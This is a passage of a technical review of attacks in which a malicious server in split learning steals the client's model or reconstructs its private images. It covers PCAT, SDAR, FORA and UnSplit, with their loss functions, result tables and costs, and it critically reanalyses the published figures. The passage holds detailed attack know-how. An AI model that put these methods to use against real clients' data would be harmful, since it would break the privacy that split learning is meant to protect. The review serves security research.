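Two refinements bring the substitute's training closer to the client's. The first is label alignment, the label matching in step 2. If a batch from the client contains six 3s and two 7s, the server also trains the substitute on six 3s and two 7s. Gradients depend on the labels in a batch, and Gao and Zhang believe that matching the labels makes the substitute and the server model move in more consistent directions. Alignment reduced the accuracy gap from 1.95 to 1.09 points on MNIST, with 25 images per class, and from 9.06 to 6.01 points on CIFAR-10, with 100 per class.

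The second refinement is to start the attack late. In the first batches the server model is little better than random, and its gradients can mislead the substitute. With one example of each digit, skipping the first 100 batches raised the accuracy from 89.57% to 91.05%. If the attacker waits too long, the substitute loses the guidance of the intermediate server models. Gao and Zhang recommend starting when the original network's accuracy begins to rise and its loss begins to fall, but they found that even a badly timed start worked better than attacking after training.

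### Results for U-shaped networks

In a U-shaped network, the server adds a second substitute, h̃, for the client's last layers. It trains f̃ and h̃ together on its own labelled examples by reducing the loss of h̃(g(f̃(X′))). The client keeps its labels, so the server cannot use label alignment and picks its examples at random. The next table compares the accuracy of this attack with that of the two-part attack.

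| Dataset | Server's images per class | Two-part network (%) | U-shaped network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 90.77 | 72.30 |
| MNIST | 5 | 96.89 | 91.83 |
| MNIST | 25 | 97.91 | 96.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 49.03 | 36.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 89.42 | 93.28 |

Hiding the labels and the last layers makes the attack harder when the server has few examples, but on MNIST it makes almost no difference when the server has 25 examples per class.

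The last CIFAR-10 result is unexpected. A server with access to less of the network and none of the labels should not do better than one attacking a two-part network, yet its score is almost 4 points higher. It is also slightly above the original two-part network's 93.2%. Gao and Zhang don't explain this, and they give no separate score for the original U-shaped network.

The label-inference results make the 93.28% accuracy look even stranger. To infer the client's secret labels, the server feeds the client's real intermediate outputs through the server model and into h̃. With 100 images per class, this gave the right label 93.08% of the time, while the fully stolen network, which also uses the substitute for the first layers, was 82.56% accurate. Replacing the real client model with the substitute therefore seems to lower accuracy by about 10 points. With 250 images per class, the figures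 are 93.23% and 93.28%, so the same replacement appears not to lower accuracy at all. The 93.28% may be an error or a lucky run, and it is poor evidence that U-shaped networks are as easy to steal as two-part ones.

### Where the server's examples come from

For every attack result in the tables for two-part and U-shaped accuracy, the server's examples were part of the client's private training set. Gao and Zhang say the server can collect this auxiliary data from public sources, but in these runs it had images that split learning is meant to keep from it.

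*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* criticises PCAT for relying unduly on access to private data, which it considers unreasonable because split learning is meant to train models without sharing raw data. The criticism applies to most of the evidence for PCAT more than to the method, since the training procedure doesn't require private examples. Zhu and colleagues classify PCAT, like their own attack, as needing similar labelled data, but note that PCAT allows this data to come from the private set.

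Using private examples could make the attack look stronger than it is. The server model has already trained on those images, so it is likely to classify them unusually well and give the substitute better guidance than other images would. Gao and Zhang also ran some attacks with other data. They set aside a tenth of each benchmark's training images as public data, gave the rest to the client, and let the server use only the public part.

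On MNIST, ten public images per class gave an accuracy of 98.01%, a gap of 0.99 points. Using 25 private images per class gave 97.91%, so access to private data seems to make no difference there. On CIFAR-10, 20 public images per class gave 82.77%, a gap of 10.43 points, even though the client held only the first block of layers. With the same cut, 50 private images per class gave 91.1%. Those images were both private and more numerous, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the higher accuracy.

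Even these public images come from the same collection as the client's and have the same size, cropping and labelling. A hospital's server would more likely have scans from other machines and other patients. In the closest test of that situation, Gao and Zhang used photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, to attack a client that trained on CIFAR-10. They gave the server private images, public images, an equal mix of public and ImageNet images, or only ImageNet images, always with CIFAR-10's class labels. They report that the attack works better the more closely the server's data resemble the client's.

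The labels also restrict the choice of data. Zhu and colleagues point out that, for both PCAT and their own attack, the auxiliary data may only contain classes from the client's task. A server could not use CIFAR-100 to attack a CIFAR-10 network because, although the datasets are similar, CIFAR-100's 100 classes are different.

### SDAR pushes the substitute's outputs towards the client's

A substitute can work well with the server model on a few images and still behave differently from the client model on others. Zhu and colleagues saw this when they tried a basic version of PCAT on a client that held 15 of ResNet-20's 20 layers. The loss on the server's images fell about as low as the loss on the client's, but the substitute's outputs did not follow the same pattern as the client's. A decoder trained to turn the substitute's outputs back into images failed on the client's outputs. The substitute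 had overfitted by learning features of the server's images that did not carry over to the client's images.

To steal the model, SDAR also uses the intermediate outputs, which PCAT does not use at this stage. The server trains a discriminator, d, a small network that estimates the probability that a given output came from the real client model. It then trains the substitute to produce outputs that the discriminator rates as real. Generative adversarial networks use the same method to produce realistic images.

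The discriminator minimises the first expression and the substitute the second:

L(d) = BCE(d(f̃(X′)), 0) + BCE(d(f(X)), 1)

L(f̃) = ℓ(g(f̃(X′)), Y′) + λ · BCE(d(f̃(X′)), 1)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −ln p when the target is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0, where p is the discriminator's estimate. If the discriminator gives one of the substitute's outputs a 10% chance of being the client's, the substitute's penalty is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. If the discriminator can't tell the two apart and gives a 50% chance, the penalty falls to −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0.02 for two-part networks, so the classification loss remains the main objective and the discriminator only slightly pushes the substitute towards outputs that resemble the client's.

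The server can also give the discriminator each example's label, so that the discriminator learns what the client's outputs look like for each class, such as cats, and not just in general. A second discriminator helps the decoder by scoring how real its recovered images look.

Zhu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and measured the mean squared error of the images they recovered from CIFAR-10.

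| Version of SDAR | Error of the recovered images |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.0212 |
| Without label information | 0.0229 |
| Without the decoder's discriminator | 0.0234 |
| Without the substitute's discriminator | 0.0579 |
| Without either discriminator | 0.0607 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the discriminator that compares the substitute's outputs with the client's. The server cannot learn from the images it already has how the client model processes other images, but it can learn some of this from the intermediate outputs.

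In these tests the server had as many images as the client, far more than in Gao and Zhang's experiments. Cutting the server's data to 5% of the client's raised the error moderately, from 0.0212 to 0.0297. On CIFAR-100, removing ten of the 100 classes from the server's data raised the error from 0.022 to 0.0329. Zhu and colleagues also tested the attack without assuming that the server knows the client's architecture, and it worked almost as well.

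For U-shaped networks, SDAR also trains a substitute for the client's last layers, as PCAT does. This substitute easily memorises the server's examples, so the server replaces 10% to 40% of its own labels with random ones, depending on the dataset and network. Without the random labels, label inference was much less accurate, and in the worst case it was worse than random guessing.

In SDAR, the server infers labels by feeding the client's real intermediate outputs through the server model, so the 98% accuracy of those labels tests only the substitute for the last layers. Zhu and colleagues, however, treat that accuracy as proof that the server model leaks information about the private data.

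### FORA works without labels or the server model

FORA, the attack in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, relies even more heavily on the intermediate outputs and uses neither the server model nor any labels. The server has only unlabelled images of the same general kind as the client's. It trains a substitute whose outputs for those images collectively resemble the outputs the server receives from the client.

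The idea came from comparing networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All of them learned to tell whether a face is smiling, but they focused on different parts of the face. The paper calls these tendencies a model's "representation preferences" and argues that they leave a recognisable pattern in the intermediate outputs.

FORA uses two measures to bring the substitute's pattern closer to the client's. One is a discriminator like SDAR's. The other is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two groups of data. It relies on a kernel, k, a function that gives a high value to two similar outputs and a low value to two different ones. If a and a′ stand for outputs of the substitute, and b and b′ for outputs of the client, the squared distance in its standard form is

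MMD² = average of k(a, a′) + average of k(b, b′) − 2 · average of k(a, b).

If the two groups have the same distribution, an output resembles members of the other group as much as members of its own, and the distance is zero. FORA combines several kernels because one kernel may miss differences that another detects. The server updates the substitute throughout training, then trains a network to turn the substitute's outputs back into images. It applies that network to the intermediate outputs it saved from the client's final round.

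In the tests, the server's data and architecture differed from the client's. To attack a client that held CIFAR-10 images, the server used 5,000 images from CINIC-10, a related collection, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR-10. To attack a client that held photographs of celebrities, it used 10,000 faces from a different source. The clients used MobileNet and ResNet-18, while the server built its substitute models from the simpler blocks of VGG networks.

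When the client held two blocks of layers, the FORA substitute's outputs on CIFAR-10 had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the client's, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. A PCAT substitute reached 0.59, even with 5% of the client's private images. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* explains that PCAT only makes its outputs suit the server model, while FORA imitates the client model directly.

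Data similar to the client's still help the attack. The paper scores recovered images by structural similarity, where 1 means identical to the original. When the server used images from the client's own benchmark instead of outside images, the score rose from 0.476 to 0.777 for faces, but only from 0.830 to 0.832 for CIFAR-10. The server did not need examples of every class, and could recover the client's photographs of animals even when its own images included no animals.

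SDAR and FORA mainly aim to reconstruct the client's inputs, and neither paper reports how accurately its substitute classifies new images when connected to the server model. Better reconstructions suggest a better copy, because the attacker trains the decoder on the substitute's outputs and then applies it to the client's. *Model Rake* (2025), a paper on defences, treats intermediate outputs as data a server can use to train replacements for client models.

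FORA's copy may be inaccurate because FORA matches groups of outputs, not the output for each image. If cats and dogs were equally common, a substitute that swapped their outputs could match the client's overall distribution perfectly, and the server model would then mislabel every cat and dog. FORA can't detect this error because it has no labels. SDAR can, because it keeps PCAT's classification loss and adds the comparison of outputs to it, so it is more likely than FORA to produce a working copy of the client model.

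Zhu and colleagues compared the assumptions of five attacks in which the server infers data during split learning, including UnSplit, PCAT and SDAR. They found that each requires either auxiliary data or some knowledge of the client model. They leave open whether an attack could succeed with neither, but expect that doing so would be very difficult if not impossible.

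## Comparisons between the two kinds of attack

UnSplit needs the client's architecture but no examples, while PCAT needs labelled examples but not the architecture. Gao and Zhang compared the two attacks by the accuracy of the stolen network. Their figures for the two attacks come from different networks, so UnSplit's much lower accuracy may not mean that it is the weaker attack.

### PCAT's results against UnSplit's

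The PCAT server held five labelled images of each digit for MNIST and 50 of each class for CIFAR-10, all from the client's private training set. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy gap in brackets.

| | UnSplit | PCAT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original network | 98 | 99 |
| MNIST, one client layer | 93.75 (4.25) | 98.75 (0.25) |
| MNIST, two client layers | 63.3 (34.7) | 96.79 (2.21) |
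| CIFAR-10, original network | 71 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, one client layer | 43.69 (27.31) | 91.1 (2.1) |
| CIFAR-10, two client layers | 22.12 (48.88) | 78.57 (14.63) |

The raw accuracies for CIFAR-10 are misleading because the original networks differ in accuracy by 22 points. Even a perfect copy of the network UnSplit attacked would score 71%, less than PCAT's worst result. The gap in accuracy between the original network and the copy is a fairer measure, and PCAT's gap is smaller in every row.

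In their introduction, Gao and Zhang compare a gap of 48.88 points for UnSplit with one of 4.78 points for PCAT. The PCAT figure is for a server holding 1% to 5% of the client's data. With 50 images per class, or about 1%, PCAT's gap was 14.63 points.

### Where the UnSplit figures come from

Gao and Zhang seem to have copied three of the four UnSplit figures from Erdoğan and colleagues, who report accuracies of 93.75% on MNIST with three client layers, 63.3% on MNIST with six, and 43.69% on CIFAR-10 with four. A rerun would start from different random parameters, so it would be unlikely to match all three to the last digit. The 98% and 71% for the original networks also match.

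The numbers of layers differ because Gao and Zhang count a whole block as one layer. In their MNIST network, a block consists of a convolution, a ReLU and a max pooling step. If Erdoğan and colleagues count each step separately, one block is three layers and two blocks are six, which are the depths of the matching MNIST figures. On CIFAR-10, depth 4 would fit a block of two convolutions, each followed by a ReLU. But VGG16's first block also ends with max pooling, so depth 5 would be at least as good a match. UnSplit scored 46.75% at depth 5, 3 points more than at depth 4.

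This difference in counting probably explains why Gao and Zhang describe a collapse at two layers, while UnSplit's published MNIST results decline slowly over the first three. It also means the table omits the shallowest cuts, where UnSplit works best.

The origin of the 22.12% is less clear. It doesn't appear in the 2022 paper by Erdoğan and colleagues, whose lowest CIFAR-10 result is 18.54%, with six client layers. If each operation counts as a layer, two blocks of VGG16 would be ten layers, more than the client had in any of that paper's tests. Gao and Zhang cite a 2021 preprint of the UnSplit paper, which may have contained other results, but they more likely ran the attack themselves. Their introduction attributes the 22.12% to VGG16 and also describes UnSplit's attempts to recover images from a VGG16 client. If the figure comes from VGG16, the original network's accuracy should be 93.2%,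 which makes UnSplit's gap 71 points instead of 49.

### What the accuracy figures support

The comparison is fairest on MNIST, where the two original networks were almost equally accurate. With two blocks on the client's side, UnSplit scored 63.3% by using the architecture, and PCAT scored 96.79% by using 50 labelled digits.

UnSplit's 63.3% is also almost the same as the 63.38% that Gao and Zhang's server achieved by training on its own with 50 labelled digits. At this depth, a server with those digits could therefore have done about as well without attacking the client.

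PCAT's advantage on CIFAR-10 depends more on how much data the server has. With ten images per class and two client blocks, PCAT fell 44 points short of the original network, not much better than the 49-point gap listed for UnSplit. It needed hundreds of labelled images to clearly outperform UnSplit.

PCAT also uses the server model, which UnSplit's search ignores. The results show that a small labelled set and the server model together can help an attacker more than knowing the architecture. They don't show that knowing the architecture is useless, because the network, data and attack method also differed. A server that knows the architecture and has labelled examples can use both by running PCAT with the client's architecture.

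### Inferring labels in U-shaped networks

Gao and Zhang also compared how well the two attacks infer secret labels, and UnSplit did better in one of the two tests. When the client's last part was a single layer, UnSplit inferred every label on both datasets, while PCAT got 98.82% right on MNIST and 93.42% on CIFAR-10. PCAT used five labelled images per class for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10, whereas UnSplit used none.

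With two layers in the last part of the model, UnSplit's accuracy at inferring labels dropped to 9.1% on MNIST and 8.1% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than random guessing. PCAT still correctly inferred 96.58% and 92.57% of the labels. Erdoğan and colleagues had designed UnSplit's label attack for a single layer only.

UnSplit's better result is weak evidence that a client should keep its architecture secret, because a server can usually work out the shape of a single layer anyway.

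### Attacks on the same ResNet-20 network

Zhu and colleagues ran UnSplit, PCAT and SDAR against the same ResNet-20 networks, which avoided the problem of comparing attacks on different victims. They scored the images and labels that each attack recovered, but not the accuracy of the stolen model.

In the main runs, all three attackers built their substitutes with the client's architecture, so PCAT knew as much about the client model as UnSplit did. PCAT and SDAR also had as many labelled images as the client, though none from the client's private set. The experiment therefore tests how much labelled data helps an attacker who already knows the architecture, not whether data can replace that knowledge. The table gives the mean squared error of the recovered CIFAR-10 images in two-part networks.

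| Split level | Layers held by the client | PCAT | SDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 0.0237 | 0.0084 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.0337 | 0.0118 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.0382 | 0.0140 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.0568 | 0.0212 |

The images UnSplit reconstructed were unrecognisable at every level, and Zhu and colleagues left them out of their main comparison. As they point out, matching intermediate outputs don't guarantee matching images. Knowing the architecture was not enough against these networks. The attack was so slow that Zhu and colleagues ran it only on the last batch of 128 images, but this probably didn't hurt its results much, since Erdoğan and colleagues had used sets of ten.

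PCAT did much better than UnSplit, but its error at the shallowest cut was slightly higher than SDAR's at the deepest. At level 7, pixels in PCAT's reconstructions were typically off by about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those in SDAR's by about 0.15.

The rerun may understate PCAT's performance. PCAT's code was not public, so Zhu and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They say they included label alignment and a 100-batch delay before the attack starts. They don't mention PCAT's final step, in which the server adjusts each recovered image until the substitute's output for it matches the client's. Leaving out that step would make the images worse but wouldn't affect the stolen model.

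The choice of victim model also affects the results. Zhu and colleagues note that PCAT's original CIFAR-10 tests used a network with up to 512 filters per layer, while their own has 16 to 64. Doubling the number of filters improved SDAR's reconstructions, which they attribute to the larger intermediate outputs carrying more information about the image. In ResNet-20, the client sends 8,192 numbers per CIFAR-10 image at levels 4 to 6, but only 4,096 at level 7. The error of both attacks rises most between levels 6 and 7. Either the smaller output or the added layers could be responsible, and the results don't separate the two causes.

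In U-shaped networks, SDAR inferred about 98% of the CIFAR-10 labels at every level. PCAT's accuracy fell with depth, and at level 7 it was no better than random guessing. In Gao and Zhang's own tests, where the server held nine convolutional layers of VGG16, PCAT had inferred about 93% of labels. The ResNet-20 server held only four convolutional layers at level 7, and a smaller server model probably leaks less.

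A server can fail to infer labels and still steal a working model. Label inference combines the client's real first layers with a substitute for the last ones, whereas the stolen network uses substitutes for both. Because the server trains both substitutes together, they can adapt to each other and classify images correctly even if the substitute for the last layers does not work with the real client's outputs. Zhu and colleagues did not report the stolen network's accuracy, but it was probably much better than random guessing, because PCAT's server also had enough labelled images to train a useful network without the client.

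### FORA against PCAT and UnSplit

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* compares FORA with UnSplit and PCAT in the same way, on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity photographs. PCAT used 5% of the private CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the private celebrity photographs, while FORA used only outside images. The table gives the structural similarity between the recovered images and the originals, where 1 means identical.

| Split point | UnSplit, CIFAR-10 | PCAT, CIFAR-10 | FORA, CIFAR-10 | UnSplit, faces | PCAT, faces | FORA, faces |
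|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.926 | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.170 | 0.316 | 0.476 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.291 | 0.622 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.191 |
| 4 | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.030 | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.192 |

UnSplit almost failed even at the shallowest cut, which agrees with the ResNet-20 results. FORA did best everywhere except at the deepest CIFAR-10 cut, where all three attacks scored poorly. At that cut, PCAT beat FORA on a measure based on squared error, but FORA's images scored better on one designed to reflect human perception.

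The comparison also covers how closely each substitute's outputs matched the client's at the second cut, which is more directly relevant to model stealing. On faces, the cosine similarity was 0.333 for UnSplit, 0.480 for PCAT and 0.778 for FORA, and the squared errors were 50.8, 1.35 and 0.75 respectively. UnSplit's somewhat lower cosine similarity cannot explain an error almost 40 times PCAT's, so its outputs must also have been several times too large. This fits the algebraic argument that UnSplit's search cannot determine the scale of the client's weights, although *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* does not test that explanation.

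### Comparisons with attacks on finished models

He, Zhang and Lee's 2019 attacks target collaborative inference, in which two parties jointly run a network that they have already trained. Zhu and colleagues consider this setting easier to attack than split learning, because the client model no longer changes. As Erdoğan and colleagues describe them, the three attacks assume different resources:

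- The white-box attacker knows the architecture and the parameters, and only has to search for the input.
- The black-box attacker knows neither, but can send queries and knows something about the training data.
- The query-free attacker knows the architecture and something about the training data, but cannot send queries.

Erdoğan and colleagues compared the images UnSplit recovered with those from the white-box and query-free attacks. They gave no attacker a dataset, and averaged the results over six split depths. The white-box attack recovered the best images, as they expected, and UnSplit came second. The lack of data probably favoured UnSplit, because the query-free attack normally relies on data. Both attackers knew the architecture, so the comparison doesn't measure how much that knowledge helps.

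The black-box attack allows a more direct estimate of how much knowing the architecture helps, since it matched UnSplit's image quality after 12 to 76 queries. Erdoğan and colleagues did not measure how many queries the attack would need to match the accuracy of UnSplit's copied model.

The UnSplit paper compares its attack on MNIST with the hijacking attack of Pasquini and colleagues, which needs data similar to the client's but not knowledge of the client model's architecture. UnSplit's reconstructed images were about as accurate as the hijacker's until the hijacker had trained for around 1,000 iterations. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, SDAR's images were only slightly worse than the hijacker's, although SDAR is passive.

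### Computing costs

Gao and Zhang estimate the cost of stealing a model from the number of arithmetic operations needed to pass one image through each part of the network. They write F_c for the client model, F̃_c for the substitute and F_s for the server model. The client has K images and the server has k, and the attacks make n and N passes over them:

UnSplit: n · K · F_c

PCAT: N · k · (F̃_c + F_s)

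The MNIST calculation uses K = 54,000, k = 50, n = 20 and N = 2,000. Processing one image takes 376,510 operations in the client model or the substitute and 58,920 in the server model. With these values, UnSplit needs about 407 billion operations and PCAT needs about 44 billion, so UnSplit needs roughly nine times as many.

The estimate for UnSplit assumes 20 steps per batch, which doesn't match how the attack runs. Zhu and colleagues, who followed the original implementation, used 1,000 rounds per batch, each with 100 steps to adjust the images and 100 to adjust the parameters, for a total of 200,000 steps. But a server that only wants the model doesn't have to attack all 54,000 images. For a set of ten, the number Erdoğan and colleagues used, 200,000 steps take about 753 billion operations. That is 17 times as many as PCAT needs, but a server could easily handle it.

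UnSplit's running time becomes prohibitive only if the server wants every image. Zhu and colleagues timed one training step together with the attack on its batch, using half of a data-centre graphics processor. At level 4, this took 0.11 seconds with PCAT, 0.16 with SDAR and 4,213 with UnSplit. At level 7, PCAT took 0.13 seconds, SDAR 0.17 and UnSplit 6,930, or almost two hours. A full training run of 20,000 steps at level 7 would take about 44 minutes with PCAT, just under an hour with SDAR and more than four years with UnSplit. UnSplit has to search again for each new batch, whereas PCAT and SDAR train a decoder that they can apply to all batches.

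## Experiments that vary only knowledge of the architecture

The published comparisons between UnSplit and PCAT change several things at once, so they can't isolate the effect of knowing the architecture. A cleaner experiment keeps the attack, the victim and the server's data the same and changes only the substitute's architecture, using the client's own architecture in one run and a wrong one in another. Any difference in the results beyond chance is then due to using the wrong architecture.

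Let A(s) be the accuracy of the stolen network when the substitute has architecture s, and let s* be the client's architecture. Knowing s* adds A(s*) − A(s) percentage points of accuracy for a server that would otherwise have chosen s. For a server that would otherwise have tried several architectures and kept the best, it adds only A(s*) − max A(s), where the maximum is over the architectures tried.

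Gao and Zhang varied only the attacker's knowledge of the architecture in PCAT and measured the accuracy of the stolen network. Zhu and colleagues did the same with SDAR and PCAT and measured the quality of the recovered images. In both cases the server also had labelled examples, so the results apply to an attacker who already has data. Neither group tested UnSplit with a wrong architecture.

### PCAT with mismatched substitutes

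For MNIST, Gao and Zhang gave the server five labelled images of each digit. The client held two groups of layers, each with a convolution, a ReLU and a max pooling step. The simpler substitute had one of these groups, and the more complex one had both groups plus an extra convolution and ReLU.

For CIFAR-10, the server had 250 images per class. The client's two groups each had two convolutions. The simpler substitute had one convolution per group, and the more complex one had three. A fourth substitute used two residual blocks instead. A residual block uses a "skip connection" to add its input to the output of its layers, so the layers only have to compute a change to the input.

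The table gives the accuracy of each stolen network, its gap from the original, and how much better the client's own architecture did. The last column is the mean squared error between the substitute's outputs and the client's.

| Substitute | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Advantage of the right architecture (points) | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, same as client | 97.17 | 1.89 | – | 0.133 |
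| MNIST, more complex | 97.13 | 1.93 | 0.04 | 0.141 |
| MNIST, simpler | 73.60 | 25.46 | 23.57 | 0.387 |
| CIFAR-10, same as client | 88.90 | 4.30 | – | 0.0134 |
| CIFAR-10, more complex | 88.35 | 4.85 | 0.55 | 0.0166 |
| CIFAR-10, simpler | 87.54 | 5.66 | 1.36 | 0.0279 |
| CIFAR-10, residual blocks | 84.96 | 8.24 | 3.94 | 0.0511 |

The client's architecture scored highest on both datasets, but its lead over the more complex substitute was tiny. On MNIST, the lead was 0.04 percentage points, or four of the 10,000 test images.

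Each accuracy is a single figure without an error range, but other results in the same paper give a rough idea of how much chance matters. With five private images per digit and the same cut, PCAT scored 97.17% here and 96.79%, 96.89% and 97.31% in other MNIST tests. With 250 images per class on CIFAR-10, it scored 88.90% here and 89.42% and 89.48% elsewhere. Results from what looks like the same experiment can therefore differ by 0.5 or 0.6 points. The lead over the more complex substitutes is no larger than that, so it may be due to chance. The 1.36-point difference is probably real, and the two largest losses certainly look real.

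The main MNIST results for PCAT also seem to come from a substitute that matches the client model's architecture, because Gao and Zhang estimate exactly the same number of operations for the two models. Their claim that PCAT works without knowing the architecture therefore depends heavily on these mismatch tests, which support it when the server chooses a large enough substitute of the same general type.

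On CIFAR-10, the amount of data had a much larger effect than the use of residual blocks. Using residual blocks lowered the score by about 4 points, while cutting the server's images from 250 to 10 per class lowered it by about 40.

### Why a substitute should be too large rather than too small

A larger network can usually do everything that a smaller one can. Suppose the client has two convolutions and the substitute has three. The substitute can set the kernels of its third convolution to 1 at the centre of the matching channel and 0 everywhere else, which copies each number unchanged. A ReLU after it also changes nothing, because the previous ReLU's outputs are already zero or positive. The larger substitute can therefore match the client exactly.

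In general, if the functions that a small architecture can compute are a subset of those that a large one can compute, then

lowest possible error of the large architecture ≤ lowest possible error of the small one.

A smaller network cannot always copy a larger one. The function |x|, which removes a number's minus sign, equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so a network with two neurons can compute it. A network with one neuron can only produce a flat stretch joined to a slope. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, |x| is 1, 0 and 1, and the best the single neuron can do is 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Training cannot remove the remaining error. A network with three neurons can also compute |x| if the third has a weight of zero.

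The inequality applies to the best possible parameters, which training may not find. A large substitute has more parameters to fit to the same few images and could memorise them. This did little harm to PCAT's more complex substitutes, even with 50 digit images, but they were only slightly larger than the client's model. Gao and Zhang conclude that a more complex substitute has a better chance of success. Their results support this for modest increases in size.

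Both simpler substitutes had half as many convolutions as the client, yet one lost 23.57 points and the other 1.36. One reason may be how much of the image each output depends on. With the usual settings for these networks, each number the client sends depends on a patch of 16 × 16 pixels on either dataset. The simpler CIFAR-10 substitute would cover 10 × 10 pixels, but the simpler digit substitute, with one 5 × 5 convolution followed by 2 × 2 pooling, would cover only 6 × 6, a small part of a digit. The digit substitute would also produce a larger grid of numbers than the server model accepts, so Gao and Zhang must have changed at least one setting, and the true patch may have been larger.

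A single convolution also has no second layer to combine simple patterns into more complex ones. In addition, the MNIST server had just 50 images, compared with 2,500 for CIFAR-10. The two tests don't separate these explanations.

Size doesn't explain why the residual blocks did worst on CIFAR-10. Training may lead them to different functions, even if they could in principle compute the right one. With few images, many functions fit the server's data, and the architecture influences which one training finds.

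A server that is unsure of the architecture can set aside some labelled images, train substitutes with several architectures and keep the one that classifies those images best. With 50 MNIST digits set aside, the simpler substitute would get about 37 right and the matched one about 49, so the server would easily notice the bad choice. The server would find it much harder to tell the matched substitute from the more complex one, but choosing the wrong one would barely reduce accuracy. Zhu and colleagues similarly note that the server can try different combinations of SDAR's other settings, rerunning the attack on its saved outputs until one works.

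### Image recovery without the client's skip connections

Zhu and colleagues used ResNet-20, whose client part consists of residual blocks. In the matched runs the substitute had the same blocks, and in the mismatched runs they removed its skip connections, leaving plain convolutions. They used the same decoder design in both cases and ran five trials for each setting. The table gives the mean squared error of the recovered CIFAR-10 images, with the standard deviation in brackets.

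| Split level | SDAR, same architecture | SDAR, plain convolutions | PCAT, same architecture | PCAT, plain convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0084 (0.0002) | 0.0103 (0.0017) | 0.0237 (0.0021) | 0.0257 (0.0034) |
| 5 | 0.0118 (0.0008) | 0.0143 (0.0005) | 0.0337 (0.0048) | 0.0289 (0.0038) |
| 6 | 0.0140 (0.0009) | 0.0165 (0.0010) | 0.0382 (0.0062) | 0.0433 (0.0114) |
| 7 | 0.0212 (0.0019) | 0.0258 (0.0031) | 0.0568 (0.0062) | 0.0545 (0.0039) |

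SDAR's error rose by about a fifth at every level. PCAT's rose at two levels and fell at the other two, so knowing about the skip connections gave it no consistent benefit.

The standard deviations help show which changes are likely to be due to chance. The standard error of the difference between two averages of five trials is √((s₁² + s₂²)/5), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. For SDAR at level 5, this is √((0.0008² + 0.0005²)/5) ≈ 0.0004. The error rose by 0.0025, or about six standard errors. At the other levels, SDAR's increase was between 2.5 and 4.2 standard errors, while none of PCAT's changes reached 2.

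Zhu and colleagues report no significant loss for either attack. That is a fair summary for PCAT, but SDAR does seem to have a small loss. At level 7, its typical pixel error rose from about 0.15 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. SDAR with the wrong architecture still recovered better images than PCAT with the right one at every level, so the choice of attack mattered more than having the right architecture.

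In the same experiments, SDAR's error at level 7 was 0.0212 with the right architecture and as many auxiliary images as the client had. Cutting those images to a tenth raised the error to 0.0248. Using plain convolutions instead of the right architecture raised it to 0.0258, so in this case not knowing the structure hurt the attack about as much as losing nine-tenths of the data. The server had so many images to begin with that most of them added little.

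Skip connections in the client affected the attack more than the server's knowledge of them did. Zhu and colleagues also attacked PlainNet-20, a version of ResNet-20 without skip connections, using a matched substitute. SDAR's error at level 7 was 0.0350 on PlainNet-20 and 0.0212 on ResNet-20. They suggest that skip connections carry more information about the image through the network. The amount of client data that leaks can therefore depend on the architecture even when the server knows it in full.

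The mismatch in these runs was mild. Zhu and colleagues describe the server as knowing only the size of the client's inputs and outputs, but its substitute was the client's network with the skip connections removed and the convolutions unchanged. A server that really knew only those sizes would also have to guess the number of layers, and PCAT's MNIST test suggests that using too few layers can harm the attack far more than omitting skip connections.

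These figures measure how well images were recovered, not the accuracy of the stolen network. A substitute could be less useful to the decoder and still work just as well with the server model. Zhu and colleagues also note that Pasquini and colleagues' hijacking attack works better when the server's own encoder matches the client's architecture.

### Wrong architectures in query-based stealing

Attackers who query a finished model also have to choose a substitute model. In the Knockoff Nets attack (Orekondy et al., 2019), the attacker trains the substitute on the victim model's outputs. As in PCAT, the attacker doesn't search for the victim's parameters.

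*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) repeats this attack with an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture, its training data, what the service is for or what its classes mean. The attacker sends images from ImageNet, receives the full list of predicted probabilities for each, and starts its substitute from a large public network.

The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that the attack worked well with a different architecture as long as both the victim and the substitute had started from pretrained networks. This condition makes the result weaker evidence about architecture, because a pretrained substitute already recognises edges, textures and many objects, and its starting weights may make up for a poor match in structure. The PCAT and SDAR tests avoid this problem because their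 substitutes start from random parameters.

In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small fraction of the attacks are comparable with each other. They sort attackers by four levels of knowledge about the data, three kinds of output from the victim, and whether the substitute has the victim's architecture, which makes 24 combinations. A quarter of these have no papers, and the most popular has at most 11. They argue that a comparison is meaningful only within one combination. Comparing a known-architecture attack in one paper with an unknown-architecture attack in another is therefore weak evidence of how much knowing the architecture helps. Papers that test both options are more useful, and Oliynyk and colleagues list Orekondy and colleagues' paper among these.

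Many researchers choose a substitute smaller than the victim. Across the 47 papers, the most common substitute for ResNet34, which has 34 layers, was the 18-layer ResNet18. Researchers used ResNet18 16 times and ResNet34 itself nine times. When the victim was AlexNet, an older image classifier, they used a version with half the capacity seven times and the full network four times.

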